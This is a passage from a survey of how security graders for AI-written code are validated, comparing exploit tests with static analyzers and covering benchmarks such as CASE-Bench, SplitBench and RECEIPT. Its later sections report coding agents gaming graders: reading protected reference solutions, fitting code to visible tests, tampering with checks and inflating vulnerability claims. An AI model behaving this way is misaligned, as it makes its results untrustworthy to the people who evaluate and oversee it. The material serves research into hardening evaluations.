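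The researchers had an AI agent write new tests for all 226 CVEs they had selected, each with a real attack that enters the program from outside. For 215 of them, the tests gave the right verdicts on both the vulnerable and the fixed version. Five experts then reviewed the tests and amended those that were too narrow.

The researchers also added a control to catch security tests that only match text. It is the vulnerable program with the new lines of the official fix pasted in as comments, so its text contains the whole fix but its behavior is unchanged. If a security test passes this program, the test is checking the code's text rather than its behavior, and they dropped any task where this happened.

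A test that runs the program can still check the wrong thing. The same paper describes a SALLM benchmark test for a program that deletes files. The test checks for an expected error message but not whether the protected file still exists.

The control that leaves the code missing, which should fail both sets of tests, gave the wrong result on 8 of 762 tasks. In most of these, the service couldn't start without the missing code, so no attack could succeed and the security tests passed. The researchers withdrew the affected scenarios. They also count any set of tests that cannot run as failed instead of skipping it.

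Liang and colleagues applied similar controls when they wrote new tests for tasks from SALLM and another benchmark, CodeGuard+. Each task needed a secure program that passed every test and a *mutant*, a deliberately altered copy that still worked but failed at least one security test. Both had to give the same results in three separate runs. Language models wrote many of the candidate secure programs, but a candidate counted only if it passed the tests when run. Two models reviewed each task with no indication of which program was supposed to be secure, and then three doctoral students reviewed it.

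Liang and colleagues acknowledge that some errors could remain after these checks. A test might still reject a safe program with an unusual design, and the models and students might misread a task in the same way. Catching a single mutant also shows only that the tests can detect that one version of the flaw.

#### Many mutants instead of one

*HardSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for code that runs on or describes hardware, automatically generates five mutants (altered programs) for each task by changing a constant, swapping an operator, reversing a condition, fixing a signal at one value or removing an assignment. It kept a task only if the task's tests caught at least half of the mutants, meaning at least three of the five. After this and other screening, 924 of 1,170 tasks remained.

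On average, the tests for those tasks executed 92.5% of the code but caught only 70.2% of the mutants. Hossain and Dwyer warned about this gap between coverage and detection.

The 70.2% doesn't estimate recall for security flaws, though, because a mutant counts as caught if any test fails, including a functional one, and most random changes to a program resemble ordinary bugs more than vulnerabilities. Some changes may also have no effect on behaviour, leaving nothing to catch. A working program with a planted vulnerability gives clearer evidence about the security tests, but someone usually has to write it.

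Researchers have used mutants to evaluate static analyzers and fuzzers too. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) cites MASC, a project that tested nine detectors of misused cryptography with 20,303 mutants. MASC and most other projects change the program under inspection. The paper's own method changes the checker, at the points where it should reject something. This addresses a different risk, that one of the checker's rules stops working and nobody notices.

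### Analyzers compared with exploits on 28,984 programs

Once an exploit test has passed such checks, it can serve as the reference for measuring a grader that takes fewer resources to run. Yu and colleagues used CASE-Bench this way to measure static analyzers.

Their main experiment produced 49,590 programs. Six models wrote code for each of the 145 tasks three times under 19 conditions, most of which varied the extra project code shown to the model. Of these programs, 28,984 worked, and the exploits succeeded on 21,945 of those.

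The researchers ran two analyzers, CodeQL and Joern, on the same programs. They chose queries to match each task's type of weakness and counted an alert only if the reported path went through the code the model had written. Matching the queries gave the analyzers an advantage over ordinary use, where the type of weakness isn't known in advance.

Measured against the exploits, the analyzers had a recall of 0.60 and a precision of 0.87. Together with the number of exploited programs, these two figures are enough to reconstruct the main results:

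- **Caught:** 0.60 × 21,945 ≈ 13,200 exploitable programs.
- **Missed:** 21,945 − 13,200 ≈ 8,800 exploitable programs.
- **False alarms:** 13,200 / 0.87 ≈ 15,200 alerts in all, about 2,000 of them on programs that resisted the exploit.

The published counts are close to these:

| | Exploit succeeded | Exploit failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyzer raised an alert | 13,167 | 1,901 | 15,068 |
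| Analyzer raised no alert | 8,778 | 5,138 | 13,916 |
| **Total** | **21,945** | **7,039** | **28,984** |

Someone who had only the analyzers would report that 52% of the working programs were insecure (15,068 of 28,984). The exploits show 76%.

The second row matters most to a developer who relies on a clean report. Of the 13,916 programs that the analyzers passed, 8,778 (63%) were exploitable. The alerts did carry some information. Before the analyzers ran, a working program had a 76% chance of being exploitable. An alert raised that to 87%, and a clean result lowered it only to 63%.

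The analyzers and the exploits gave the same verdict on 63.2% of the programs, but two graders that flagged 52% and 76% of the programs at random would agree on about 51%, so kappa is only 0.25. They also agreed only moderately on which ways of choosing the extra code led to the most secure programs.

Yu and colleagues give off-by-one errors as an example of what the analyzers missed. A program with this error checks the size of its input but lets through one item too many. An analyzer that looks for the presence of a check will not flag the error.

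A recall of 60% is still good for static analysis. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* cites a study in which leading C analyzers missed between 47% and 80% of the vulnerabilities in real programs.

#### A correct total can hide wrong verdicts

Validating an analyzer requires comparing its verdicts with trusted ones sample by sample, because its total can be nearly right even when many of its verdicts are wrong. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) reviewed 1,080 model-written code samples by hand and found that 61% were secure. Semgrep passed 60% of the samples, close to the human figure, and CodeQL passed 80%. But only 65% of Semgrep's verdicts and 61% of CodeQL's matched the human ones.

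Semgrep's total came out right because its errors cancelled out. If the match rates cover all the samples, Semgrep must have missed insecure samples amounting to about 17% of the collection and wrongly flagged secure ones amounting to about 18%. CodeQL's 61% is no better than a grader would score by calling every sample secure.

On CASE-Bench, missed programs outnumbered false alarms by more than four to one, so the errors didn't cancel. Whether they cancel depends on the mix of programs, so a total that is accurate on one collection may not be accurate on another.

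### Correcting for known error rates

Epidemiologists face the same difficulty when they estimate how common a disease is with a test that misses some infected people and flags some healthy ones. The standard correction comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains the correction's derivation, which applies directly to graders.

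Let ρ be the true share of insecure programs. Let α be the grader's sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and let β be its specificity, the share of secure programs that it passes. The programs it flags are a mixture of insecure ones it caught and secure ones it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = αρ + (1 − β)(1 − ρ)

Solving for ρ gives the correction:

ρ = (flagged share + β − 1) / (α + β − 1)

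To use it, one needs α and β from programs whose status is known. CASE-Bench has these. On the historical versions of the code, the analyzers missed 17% of the vulnerable versions and flagged 13% of the patched ones, so α is 0.83 and β is 0.87. With the 52% that they flagged among model-written programs, the formula gives

ρ = (0.52 + 0.87 − 1) / (0.83 + 0.87 − 1) = 0.39 / 0.70 ≈ 56%

The correction raises the estimate from 52% to 56%, still 20 points below the 76% found using the exploits. The 56% and the other corrected values below are calculated from the published figures and are not results from Yu and colleagues.

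Chance doesn't explain the shortfall. Rogan and Gladen also gave a formula for the uncertainty that comes from estimating α and β on a limited sample. For 145 vulnerable and 145 patched versions, the formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 62% for the corrected share.

#### Why the correction failed

The correction failed because the analyzers' error rates were higher on model-written code than on the old human-written code. They missed 40% of the exploitable programs, up from 17%, and flagged 27% of the programs that resisted the exploit, up from 13%. With the 40% and 27% rates, the formula necessarily gives 76%, because those rates come from the same table as the answer.

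Updating only one of the rates wouldn't have helped much. With the new miss rate and the old false-alarm rate, the formula gives 83%, which is too high. With the old miss rate and the new false-alarm rate, it gives 45%, further from the truth than the uncorrected figure.

The rates could have changed for several reasons, and the published figures don't separate them. Models may write more code that looks defended but isn't, like the off-by-one checks. The two sets of programs also weight tasks differently. The historical versions count each task once, while the 28,984 programs count a task many times if models often wrote working code for it. Some apparent false alarms may also be real vulnerabilities that the exploit didn't trigger.

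Edwards and colleagues say that sensitivity and specificity must be "transportable" to the population under study. Static analyzers can violate this condition badly. In tests by Lunghi and colleagues, Semgrep and Bandit flagged 94% of DeepSeek's insecure programs on RiskyPy and 86% of its secure ones, but on SecEvalPlus they flagged only 12 of 347 programs. Correcting the SecEvalPlus figure with the error rates from RiskyPy gives an estimated share of insecure programs of about minus 1,080%.

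From an impossible value like that, an analyst can at least tell that the error rates don't fit. The 56% from CASE-Bench is a plausible share of insecure programs, so the analyst can tell that it is wrong only from the exploits.

#### When the grader is weak or the sample is small

The denominator of the formula, α + β − 1, measures how well a grader separates insecure programs from secure ones. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags both kinds equally often. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), which applies the correction to language models that grade other models' answers, points out that the result becomes unstable when the denominator is small. For the analyzers on CASE-Bench, the denominator was 0.70 on historical code but only 0.33 on model-written code, where dividing by it would triple any error in the flagged share.

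Rogan and Gladen argued that a procedure should be called a test only if it flags a larger share of the cases that have the condition than of the cases that don't. By that standard, Semgrep was not a test of whether DeepSeek's BaxBench applications were insecure, because it flagged a slightly larger share of the secure ones than of the insecure ones.

The sample of known programs must also be large enough and include enough secure ones. Edwards and colleagues work through an example in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arises because the study that measured the test's errors included only 32 uninfected women. Calibrating a grader on hundreds of known vulnerabilities but only a handful of secure programs would make its corrected estimates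 uncertain for the same reason.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that calibrating a grader once and reusing it on every new model assumes the grader's error rates are the same whichever model produced the output. CASE-Bench gives reason to doubt this assumption for static analyzers, although it compares old human code with model-written code rather than one model with another.

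The paper also considers an alternative called PPI++, which starts from a sample with trusted labels:

estimate = true share in the sample + λ × (flagged share overall − flagged share in the sample)

Analysts choose λ, the weight given to the grader, to make the estimate as precise as possible. For code, experts would determine which programs in the sample are insecure, and the grader's verdicts on all the programs would refine their figure. Because the estimate starts from the share of insecure programs that experts find in the sample, the sample has to represent the output under study. Experts therefore have to review new code for each model, but the estimate doesn't rely on grader error rates measured on different code.

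### The exploit verdict is an imperfect reference

The comparison on CASE-Bench treats the exploit's verdict as the truth. That is safer when the exploit succeeds than when it fails.

*MOSAIC-Bench* (2026), another benchmark for coding agents, gives evidence that an exploit test can be trusted when it reports a vulnerability. It rechecked 100 such reports, 20 from each of five types of weakness. Each attack was repeated on a fresh copy of the software and checked by hand for real harm, such as exposing data or gaining extra rights. All 100 were genuine. The 3/*n* calculation used for a fuzzer's clean inputs therefore puts the share of false alarms among such reports below about 3% with 95% confidence, at least for that mixture of weaknesses.

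The researchers didn't audit the failed attacks in the same way. They argue that the number of missed vulnerabilities is limited because each attack works on at least one version known to be vulnerable. Like the check on the vulnerable version in CASE-Bench, this shows that the attack can succeed, but not that it would succeed against a program with the same flaw in a different form.

For 40 of their tasks, Yu and colleagues wrote three variants of each attack, for example by encoding the hostile input differently. They ran these on programs that had resisted the original attack, and the variants broke 7.3% of those programs.

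If the same share applied to all 7,039 working programs that resisted the first attack, about 510 more would be exploitable, and the overall share would rise from 76% to 77%. The analyzers' recall would be between 59% and 61%, depending on how many of the 510 they had flagged. This is again only arithmetic, but it suggests that imperfect exploits aren't the main reason for the gap between the two graders.

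The 7.3% is a lower limit on what the original attacks missed in those 40 tasks, because three variants can't cover every route to the flaw.

The analyzers' precision is uncertain for the same reason. The 87% figure counts all 1,901 alerts on programs that resisted the exploit as mistakes. If any of them point to real vulnerabilities, the precision is higher, so someone would have to examine those programs before calling the alerts false.

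### Python code that passed two analyzers

CASE-Bench has a prepared attack for every program. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo, September 2026) had no prepared attacks, so a language model had to find the flaws and write the attacks itself.

One study ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python files from three sets of security-related code. At least one tool flagged 701 files, leaving 654 with no alerts. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, then read each of those 654 files five times and listed any suspected weaknesses. The study counted a suspected weakness if the model listed it in at least three of the five readings.

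For each suspected weakness, the same model wrote attacks and ran them in a container without network access. It made five separate attempts to reach a verdict, and the researchers counted the weakness as confirmed if at least three demonstrated it.

One file can have several suspected weaknesses, so the study counts both files and file-weakness pairs.

| | Files | File-weakness pairs |
|---|---|---|
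| No alert from either analyzer | 654 | – |
| Model suspected a weakness | 235 | 394 |
| Attack confirmed it | 83 | 120 |
| Attack confirmed or partly confirmed it | 95 | 140 |
| Attack did not trigger it | – | 208 |
| Inconclusive | – | 46 |

Attacks confirmed a vulnerability in 83 of the 654 clean files (12.7%), or 95 (14.5%) with the partial cases. They confirmed 120 of the 394 suspected pairs (30.5%). Dividing the 120 pairs by the 654 files would give 18%, which isn't useful because it counts some files more than once.

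The 12.7% is the share of files in which the whole procedure found a vulnerability, not the share of clean files that are vulnerable. The model flagged nothing in 419 of the files, so nobody attacked them. This is partly why the figure is so much lower than the 63% from CASE-Bench, where every program was attacked at a known weak point. The two collections also contain very different code.

Pourleyli and colleagues describe their rate as a lower bound on demonstrated exploitability, but that assumes the confirmations are right. No human checked them, and the same model both flagged the suspected vulnerabilities and judged the attacks. The researchers see a possible sign of trouble in two categories of weak random numbers, CWE-330 and CWE-338, where the model confirmed all 29 cases it had flagged. Confirmation often required only showing that the program used a generator unsuited to cryptography,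 which was already visible in the code, so this check was closer to rereading the code than to attacking it.

The result also depends heavily on one of the three collections. RedCode, which contains deliberately risky scenarios, supplied 106 of the 120 confirmed pairs:

| Collection | Files examined | Suspected pairs | Confirmed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedCode | 810 | 315 | 106 (33.7%) |
| CyberNative | 424 | 42 | 12 (28.6%) |
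| SecurityEval | 121 | 37 | 2 (5.4%) |

Language models wrote the vulnerable code in the CyberNative files, so the direct evidence about AI-written code is limited to 12 confirmed pairs. The researchers don't claim that the overall rate applies to code that an assistant writes in everyday use.

The study is more informative about which kinds of weakness the analyzers missed. The model confirmed 15 cases of CWE-338 and 9 of CWE-916, which covers password hashes that are too easy to reverse by guessing. Neither analyzer raised an alert under either number in any of the 1,355 files. Labeling partly explains the absence of CWE-338 alerts, because Bandit reported some weaknesses under the broader CWE-330. But the files with confirmed cases had no alerts at all, so the analyzers missed those cases entirely.

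The analyzers took 77 seconds to check all 1,355 files. The model took almost 29 hours and 96 million tokens to read and attack the clean ones. Pourleyli and colleagues therefore recommend attacking only selected programs.

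## Preventing passes that do not reflect safety

A grader's error rates can rise sharply once a model has access to the tests, revises its code until the alerts stop, or trains on the grader's verdicts. The model may then write code that passes the grader but is no safer.

### Three explanations for one pass

Suppose a coding agent builds the invoice shop and the grader passes it, although customers can still download strangers' invoices. This is a false negative, and the same score could result from any of three causes. The tests may never request a stranger's invoice, so the grader misses the flaw without any gaming by the agent. The agent may have seen a test in which one particular customer requests another's invoice, and written code that refuses only that request. Or the agent may have interfered with the grading, so that the result didn't depend on the shop's code.

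Unsafe code can pass because the test is weak, because the code was fitted to the tests, or because the model interfered with the grading, and each cause supports a different conclusion about the model. A pass on a weak test reveals little about the model's behaviour, since unsafe code written by an honest programmer could pass too, and the remedy is a better test. If the code is fitted to the tests, the score overstates how well it resists unseen attacks. Interference makes the score useless as a measure of ability, but it is also evidence of how the model behaves, which matters to anyone planning to let it work unsupervised.

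*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction, based on an examination of 3,810 passing runs on five general benchmarks for AI agents. The paper calls a pass "unearned" if it doesn't reflect a real solution to the task. An unearned pass counts as a violation only if there is also evidence of a specific way around the task, a deliberate choice to use it, and an actual or intended effect on the grade. In one unearned pass, an agent wrote the seven tests it was asked for but put them in a new file, although the task's marking scheme required an existing one. The grader should have detected this, but nothing suggests that the agent meant to deceive it.

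Violation rates varied widely between versions of the same model. On the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 had violations on 12 of 49 tasks (24%), and the later Claude Fable 5 had them on 36 of the same 49 (73%). Fable 5.1 had violations on 4 of the 36 tasks it passed (11%), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had none on 96. Many violations involved unintended access to a reference solution, and the researchers had not equalised what each model could reach, so the newest models may have behaved better or may have had fewer opportunities to commit violations.

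Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of these tasks than Fable 5, but Fable 5 had violations on 12 of those 13. Ranking the models by passes alone would put Fable 5 ahead almost entirely because of passes that involved violations.

Language models assigned these labels. Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs themselves and agreed on 31, and the models gave the same label in all 31. This suggests that the models label clear cases reliably, but it doesn't show how well they label runs on which people disagree.

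### Code fitted to visible tests

Liang and colleagues measured how often code passes the tests a model can see but fails held-out ones. In 2,705 runs, five models wrote Python code for 31 tasks, each with a visible and a held-out set of functional and security tests. The two sets cover different kinds of behaviour or attack, so a model can't pass the held-out tests just by memorising the visible inputs. The held-out tests ran once, after the model had finished.

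Their measure, the test-feedback overfitting rate, is

overfitting rate = (programs that pass every visible test but fail a held-out test) / (programs that pass every visible test)

They compared four conditions, with 465 programs in each:

| What the model received | Passed the visible tests | Of those, failed a held-out test | Overfitting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 213 | 12 | 5.6% |
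| Description and all visible tests | 389 | 73 | 18.8% |
| Description, then all visible failures | 360 | 49 | 13.6% |
| Description, then a few selected failures | 360 | 50 | 13.9% |

Fitting to the visible tests can't explain the 12 failures in the first row, despite the measure's name, because the models had seen no tests when they wrote those programs. The visible tests missed the problems in them. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how models learn to cheat on programming tasks, likewise warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones "is not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking". Reward hacking means earning a task's reward without doing the task. To detect it, the study used a monitor that read each program and looked for answers tailored to the visible tests.

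The jump to 18.8% is consistent with fitting, but harder tasks could also explain it. Showing the tests raised the number of programs that passed them from 213 to 389, and many of the additional programs may have been for those tasks.

The number of programs that passed both sets rose from 201 to 316 when the tests were shown, even though the overfitting rate also rose. But grading with the visible tests alone would have approved 84% of the programs in the second row, when only 68% passed both sets.

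Some models did worse when they could see the tests. On the tasks from CodeGuard+, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed all the held-out tests in 89.1% of runs when it had only the task description, and in 81.8% when it also had the visible tests. All 55 programs it wrote with the visible tests passed them, but the published rates imply that 10 of the 55 failed a held-out test. Further rounds of feedback could not have repaired those 10, because there were no visible test failures to send back to the model.

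When models were shown the tests, held-out results improved in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark and worsened in two. None of the study's comparisons between methods was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, and all the tasks were small. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) also reports that apparent security progress can diverge from held-out results, both when models repeatedly repair their code and in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

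### Code fitted to an analyzer

An analyzer's alerts are a poor measure of the safety of code that a model wrote with their guidance. Lunghi and colleagues gave three models analyzer alerts in four ways on the RiskyPy tasks and compared the results with unguided code. In all 12 comparisons, guidance significantly raised the share of programs that worked and had no alerts, by 12 to 48 percentage points. When an independent oracle, a language model that did not use the analyzers, graded security instead, the share of working, secure programs rose significantly in only two comparisons, both for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. In seven others the share fell, though not significantly.

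One method raised the share of Qwen2.5-72B's programs that worked and triggered no alerts from 19.2% to 47.0%. According to the independent oracle, the share that worked and were secure went from 34.7% to 30.6%. An evaluation based on alerts would have shown a large improvement in security when there was probably none.

Lunghi and colleagues also looked at each rule that interrupted a model as it wrote a program. With one of their methods, 8.6% to 12.1% of these cases on RiskyPy ended with a working program that no longer triggered the rule but was still insecure. The remaining vulnerability could be one that the rule never covered, so the model had not necessarily hidden anything.

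The oracle agreed only moderately with human experts, so the figure of 2 in 12 is uncertain. The analyzers' alerts can't resolve that uncertainty because the guidance was designed to remove them. Lunghi and colleagues describe grading with the same analyzers as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

On BaxBench, obeying a Semgrep alert could make an application look safer by making it unreachable. Semgrep warns against a network setting that the benchmark requires, and once a model had removed that setting, neither the functional tests nor the exploits could reach the server. With one form of guidance, the share of DeepSeek's applications that were successfully exploited dropped from 32.1% to 22.2%. But the share that worked also dropped, from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the share that worked and resisted every exploit dropped from 38.9%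 to 28.6%. The model was following bad advice rather than trying to fool the grader, but its score would still have improved if the grader had counted only successful attacks.

### How common interference is

Most graders have to run the submitted code, and many run it in the environment where the agent worked, so an agent may be able to affect its own grade. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) sorts the known cases into six kinds. An agent may obtain protected answers, supply false results, alter the checks, let one test case affect another, produce output that disrupts the grader, or misuse its network access.

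AI agents wrote 429 attacks for the study, on 180 tasks from the benchmarks Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE. The original graders accepted 230 of the attacks (54%), including one on a task that asks the agent to fix a vulnerability. This rate measures how easily the graders can be fooled. It is only weak evidence of how often agents cheat in ordinary use, because these agents were instructed to attack.

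*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined patches that had passed their tests and been used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Rajan ran 873 of these patches alongside the correct fixes, and 169 (19.4%) behaved differently on a case that the task described. A language model judged 60 of the 873 (6.9%) to be wrong fixes, and further reviews by models put the share between 6.4% and 10.5%. One of the wrong fixes removed security checks from a service that issues access tokens.

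Rajan's examples from this training data are incomplete fixes and code fitted to the tests, and none involves tampering with a grader. In training, the model learns to imitate whatever passed, regardless of how it passed.

Estimates of how many tasks accept wrong code depend on which model attacks them. Of 49 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 22.4% accepted a patch from Claude Sonnet 4 that behaved differently from the correct fix. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. Counting every passing patch would exaggerate the problem. When Sonnet 5.5 attacked without seeing the correct fix, 28 of its 91 passing patches were the correct fix.

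Interference can also make secure code look insecure. An agent that earns credit for finding vulnerabilities has a reason to make an attack appear to succeed. In *RECEIPT*, Lyu, Shieh and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 search 27 web applications for cross-site scripting (CWE-79), in which an attacker's script runs in another user's browser. When the grader checked only whether a script ran in a browser, the agent claimed 111 vulnerabilities, of which 10 were real. Many of the other claims depended on access that a real attacker would not have. Benchmarks that use model-written exploits risk the same kind of false positives.

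### What the defences achieve

#### Held-out tests

Held-out tests are the usual defence against code that is fitted to the original tests. They are most useful if they cover other kinds of attack, as in the study by Liang and colleagues. Repeating the invoice test with different customer numbers would catch a program that had memorised the original numbers, but not one that protects the download page and leaves the same invoices open through a search page.

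Outsiders can't check hidden tests for mistakes, but publishing the tests may let a model learn the answers in training or look them up.

New tests can also be wrong. Rajan had a language model write tests to reject known bad patches, and 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result (61.9%) also rejected the correct fix. Another model judged whether each new test would block the bad patch, and only 31 of the 61 "yes" judgments that could be checked by running the code were right. Rajan therefore accepts a test only if the correct fix passes it and the bad patch fails it. This method produced usable tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the same collection of training examples.

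#### A grader that the submitted code cannot alter

Houlamy and colleagues built SplitBench, which keeps the expected answers away from the submitted code. After the agent finishes, SplitBench copies the files the agent changed into a fresh environment and runs them on the test inputs. A separate program outside that environment holds the expected answers and decides whether the outputs are right. Code that takes over the test environment can still send false outputs, but it can't declare a pass.

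SplitBench rejected all 429 attacks. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers admitted a task only once its new grader rejected the attacks written for it. They then ran a harder test, in which Claude Opus 5.5 could read the grading code but not the expected answers. SplitBench rejected 126 of its 168 completed attempts (75%). Of the 42 that passed:

- 33 exploited weak tests in the original task.
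- 5 relied only on answers that were already public.
- 3 produced the right outputs without the feature or fix that the task required.
- 1 exploited a mistake made while adapting the task to SplitBench.

No flaw in SplitBench itself let an attempt through, so the remaining problem was mostly the ordinary one of weak tests. One of the three programs with the right outputs was supposed to fix a vulnerability but left it in place. A grader that checks only outputs can't detect this. Someone could review the record of how the agent worked, but Houlamy and colleagues warn that the agent writes that record and could mislead an automated reviewer.

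AI agents converted tasks at a median cost of about $10 each, and the new graders agreed with the old ones on 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons. But 22 of the 202 tasks could not be converted, some because they required leaving a service running or meeting a speed target. In 87 of the DeepSWE tasks, SplitBench also still relies on the original software's report of whether old features work, and a submission could falsify that report.

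Moving the grader to a separate environment is much less effective if the verdict still comes from the place where the submitted code runs. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, did this for 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. They then had a smaller model repeatedly attack the graders and repair the weaknesses it found. Claude Opus 5 tested each stage:

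| Claude Opus 5's success rate per attempt | Original grader | Separate grader | Separate and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating without seeing the grader | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Cheating after reading the grader | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Solving the task honestly | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Separation helped a good deal against an attacker that had not seen the grader, but hardly at all against one that had. The repairs helped against both and rejected few honest solutions. SplitBench let through a smaller share of attacks from attackers that had seen the grader, but it used different tasks and attacking models, so the results aren't directly comparable.

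A repair to a grader can fail like a security patch that blocks only the original proof-of-concept exploit. On one SWE-Bench Pro task, Luo and colleagues closed the route that an agent had used to reach protected material. When they replayed the old run, they found nothing, but another copy of the material was still accessible, and one of seven new attempts read it. They therefore run new attempts after each repair. After the final repairs, none of these attempts reached protected material, though the study covers only three tasks.

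#### Rebuilding from source

An agent may leave behind compiled programs or stored results that don't match its source code. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes a benchmark of long programming projects whose graders ignore any compiled programs the agent left and rebuild everything from source in a separate container. The rebuilt program runs under an account that can't change the score or read the expected outputs. The researchers attacked their own graders during development, and they give six examples where an early version awarded undeserved credit and describe the changes that blocked each attack.

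Rebuilding ensures that the grader tests the same source code that a reviewer would read. It does not prevent that source from containing hostile code or code fitted to the tests. It also discards anything that exists only in the agent's environment. SplitBench, which also starts from copied files, had to leave five tasks out of its comparison with the original graders because those tasks' tests checked for things like a server the agent had left running.

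#### Outside observation and a realistic attacker

The RECEIPT study shows how much several defences contribute when a grader checks reported vulnerabilities. The researchers added them one at a time and ran the agent on the same 27 applications:

| What the grader required | Claims accepted | Real vulnerabilities | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own judgement that the attack worked | 11 | 5 | 45% |
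| A script that ran in a browser | 111 | 10 | 9% |
| The same result on a fresh copy of the application | 67 | 13 | 19% |
| An attacker limited to web requests and a victim limited to ordinary browsing | 32 | 14 | 44% |
| Realistic accounts for both attacker and victim | 14 | 14 | 100% |

Watching the browser from outside the agent initially lowered precision, because the agent could produce the effect without a vulnerability. Using realistic accounts eliminated the last 18 false claims, in which the agent had acted as a trusted or more privileged user.

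The number of real discoveries also rose from 5 to 14 under stricter checking. When the agent judged its own work, it often decided too early that it had succeeded and stopped looking.

Fourteen correct claims are too few to establish perfect precision. In a larger trial on 50 applications, all 30 accepted claims were real, so precision is above about 90% with 95% confidence. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* uses a related design, in which one component creates attacks and another judges the program's behaviour from evidence that anyone can replay. Using these verdicts as a training reward improved results on held-out tests.

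Building a realistic attacker model takes work for each application. Lyu and colleagues used the project's security documentation, where it existed, to assign the roles of attacker and victim, and a wrong assignment would let false claims through. Their study also covers only one type of weakness and one model. On 45 older versions of applications with a known cross-site scripting flaw, the system found the flaw in 36% of them.

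## How the choice of grader changes conclusions about models

Someone choosing between two models may only need to know which one writes safer code. Studies that graded the same programs in several ways found that the graders' errors were often uneven enough between models to change which one appeared safer. A grader that misses 40% of exploitable programs could still identify the safer model, as long as it missed about the same share of each model's programs.

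### Ranking the same methods twice

CASE-Bench's main experiment compared 13 methods of choosing extra project code to show a model. Yu and colleagues ranked the methods by the security of the resulting programs, once with static analyzers and once with exploits.

They measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which looks at the methods in pairs. If there are no ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

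The published rank correlation between the two graders is 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, about 0 means unrelated rankings, and −1 means exactly reversed rankings. Thirteen methods form 78 pairs, so if there are no ties, the graders put 61 pairs in the same order and 17 in the opposite order.

Other changes to the analysis changed the ranking much less. Tau was 0.89 when the methods could supply as much code as they were designed to, instead of being held to a common maximum, and 0.81 when the projects were reweighted. A ranking by functional pass rate, which does not measure security, had a tau of 0.48 with the secure pass rate. The analyzers' ranking was therefore only slightly closer to the exploits' ranking than the functional ranking was.

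Some of the 17 reversals probably involve methods that hardly differ. The secure pass rates of the 13 methods ranged from 11.5% to 18.1%, and only one method was significantly better than showing the model no extra code.

Two methods did better with the analyzers and two did better with the exploits:

| Method | What it shows the model | Works | Works and resists the exploit | Favoured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
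| ProCC-Multi | Code found by a mixture of search methods | 65.1% | 14.9% | Analyzers |
| CodeGuarder | Project code and general advice from vulnerability databases | 58.8% | 16.8% | Analyzers |
| ClaudeCode-Ret | Passages that the agent Claude Code picked out | 63.8% | 16.3% | Exploits |
| Source-sink | The path of untrusted data, with the checks along it | 61.2% | 18.1% | Exploits |

"Favoured" is relative here, since CodeGuarder still had the second-highest secure pass rate when exploits did the grading.

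Yu and colleagues conclude that analyzers give better results to methods whose code contains defensive patterns, whether or not the defence works. The OpenEMR task, where only some users may amend a patient's record, shows how such code can arise. Following CodeGuarder's general advice, models often checked only that the user was logged in. The attacker was also logged in, and only 1 of 18 programs was secure. Source-sink found the project's own permission rule, and 6 of 18 programs were secure. The researchers picked this task because the methods differed so much on it, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

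The mix of weaknesses in a benchmark also affects how methods rank. On access-control tasks, Source-sink had a secure pass rate of 9.3%, against 3.1% for CodeGuarder. On memory-safety tasks, CodeGuarder was ahead, 21.8% to 19.9%. A benchmark made only of memory-safety tasks would have reversed the order of these two methods, even with the same grader.

### Techniques that were supposed to make code secure

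Researchers have published several techniques for getting safer code from a model, most of them with large reported gains. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list how the original authors graded them:

| Technique | How it works | Original security grader |
|---|---|---|
| SVEN | Adds a learned prefix that steers the model | CodeQL, on 60 scenarios |
| SafeCoder | Trains the model further on security examples | CodeQL, on a separate set of 60 scenarios |
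| CodeGuard+ | Restricts what the model can write | CodeQL and Sonar, on 91 prompts |
| PromSec | Rewrites the prompt after each scan | Bandit for Python and SpotBugs for Java, on its own collections |

Scores of 80% for both SVEN and PromSec would therefore come from different tasks and tools. A further problem is that PromSec used Bandit both to guide the rewriting and to grade the Python results.

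#### The same programs under several graders

Dai and colleagues applied all four techniques to open models and also applied PromSec to two commercial models. They used more than 2,300 Python tasks from two collections and ran three analyzers and a set of unit tests on every program. They also reproduced the original CodeQL results on the original tasks, so the dispute is about what those results mean.

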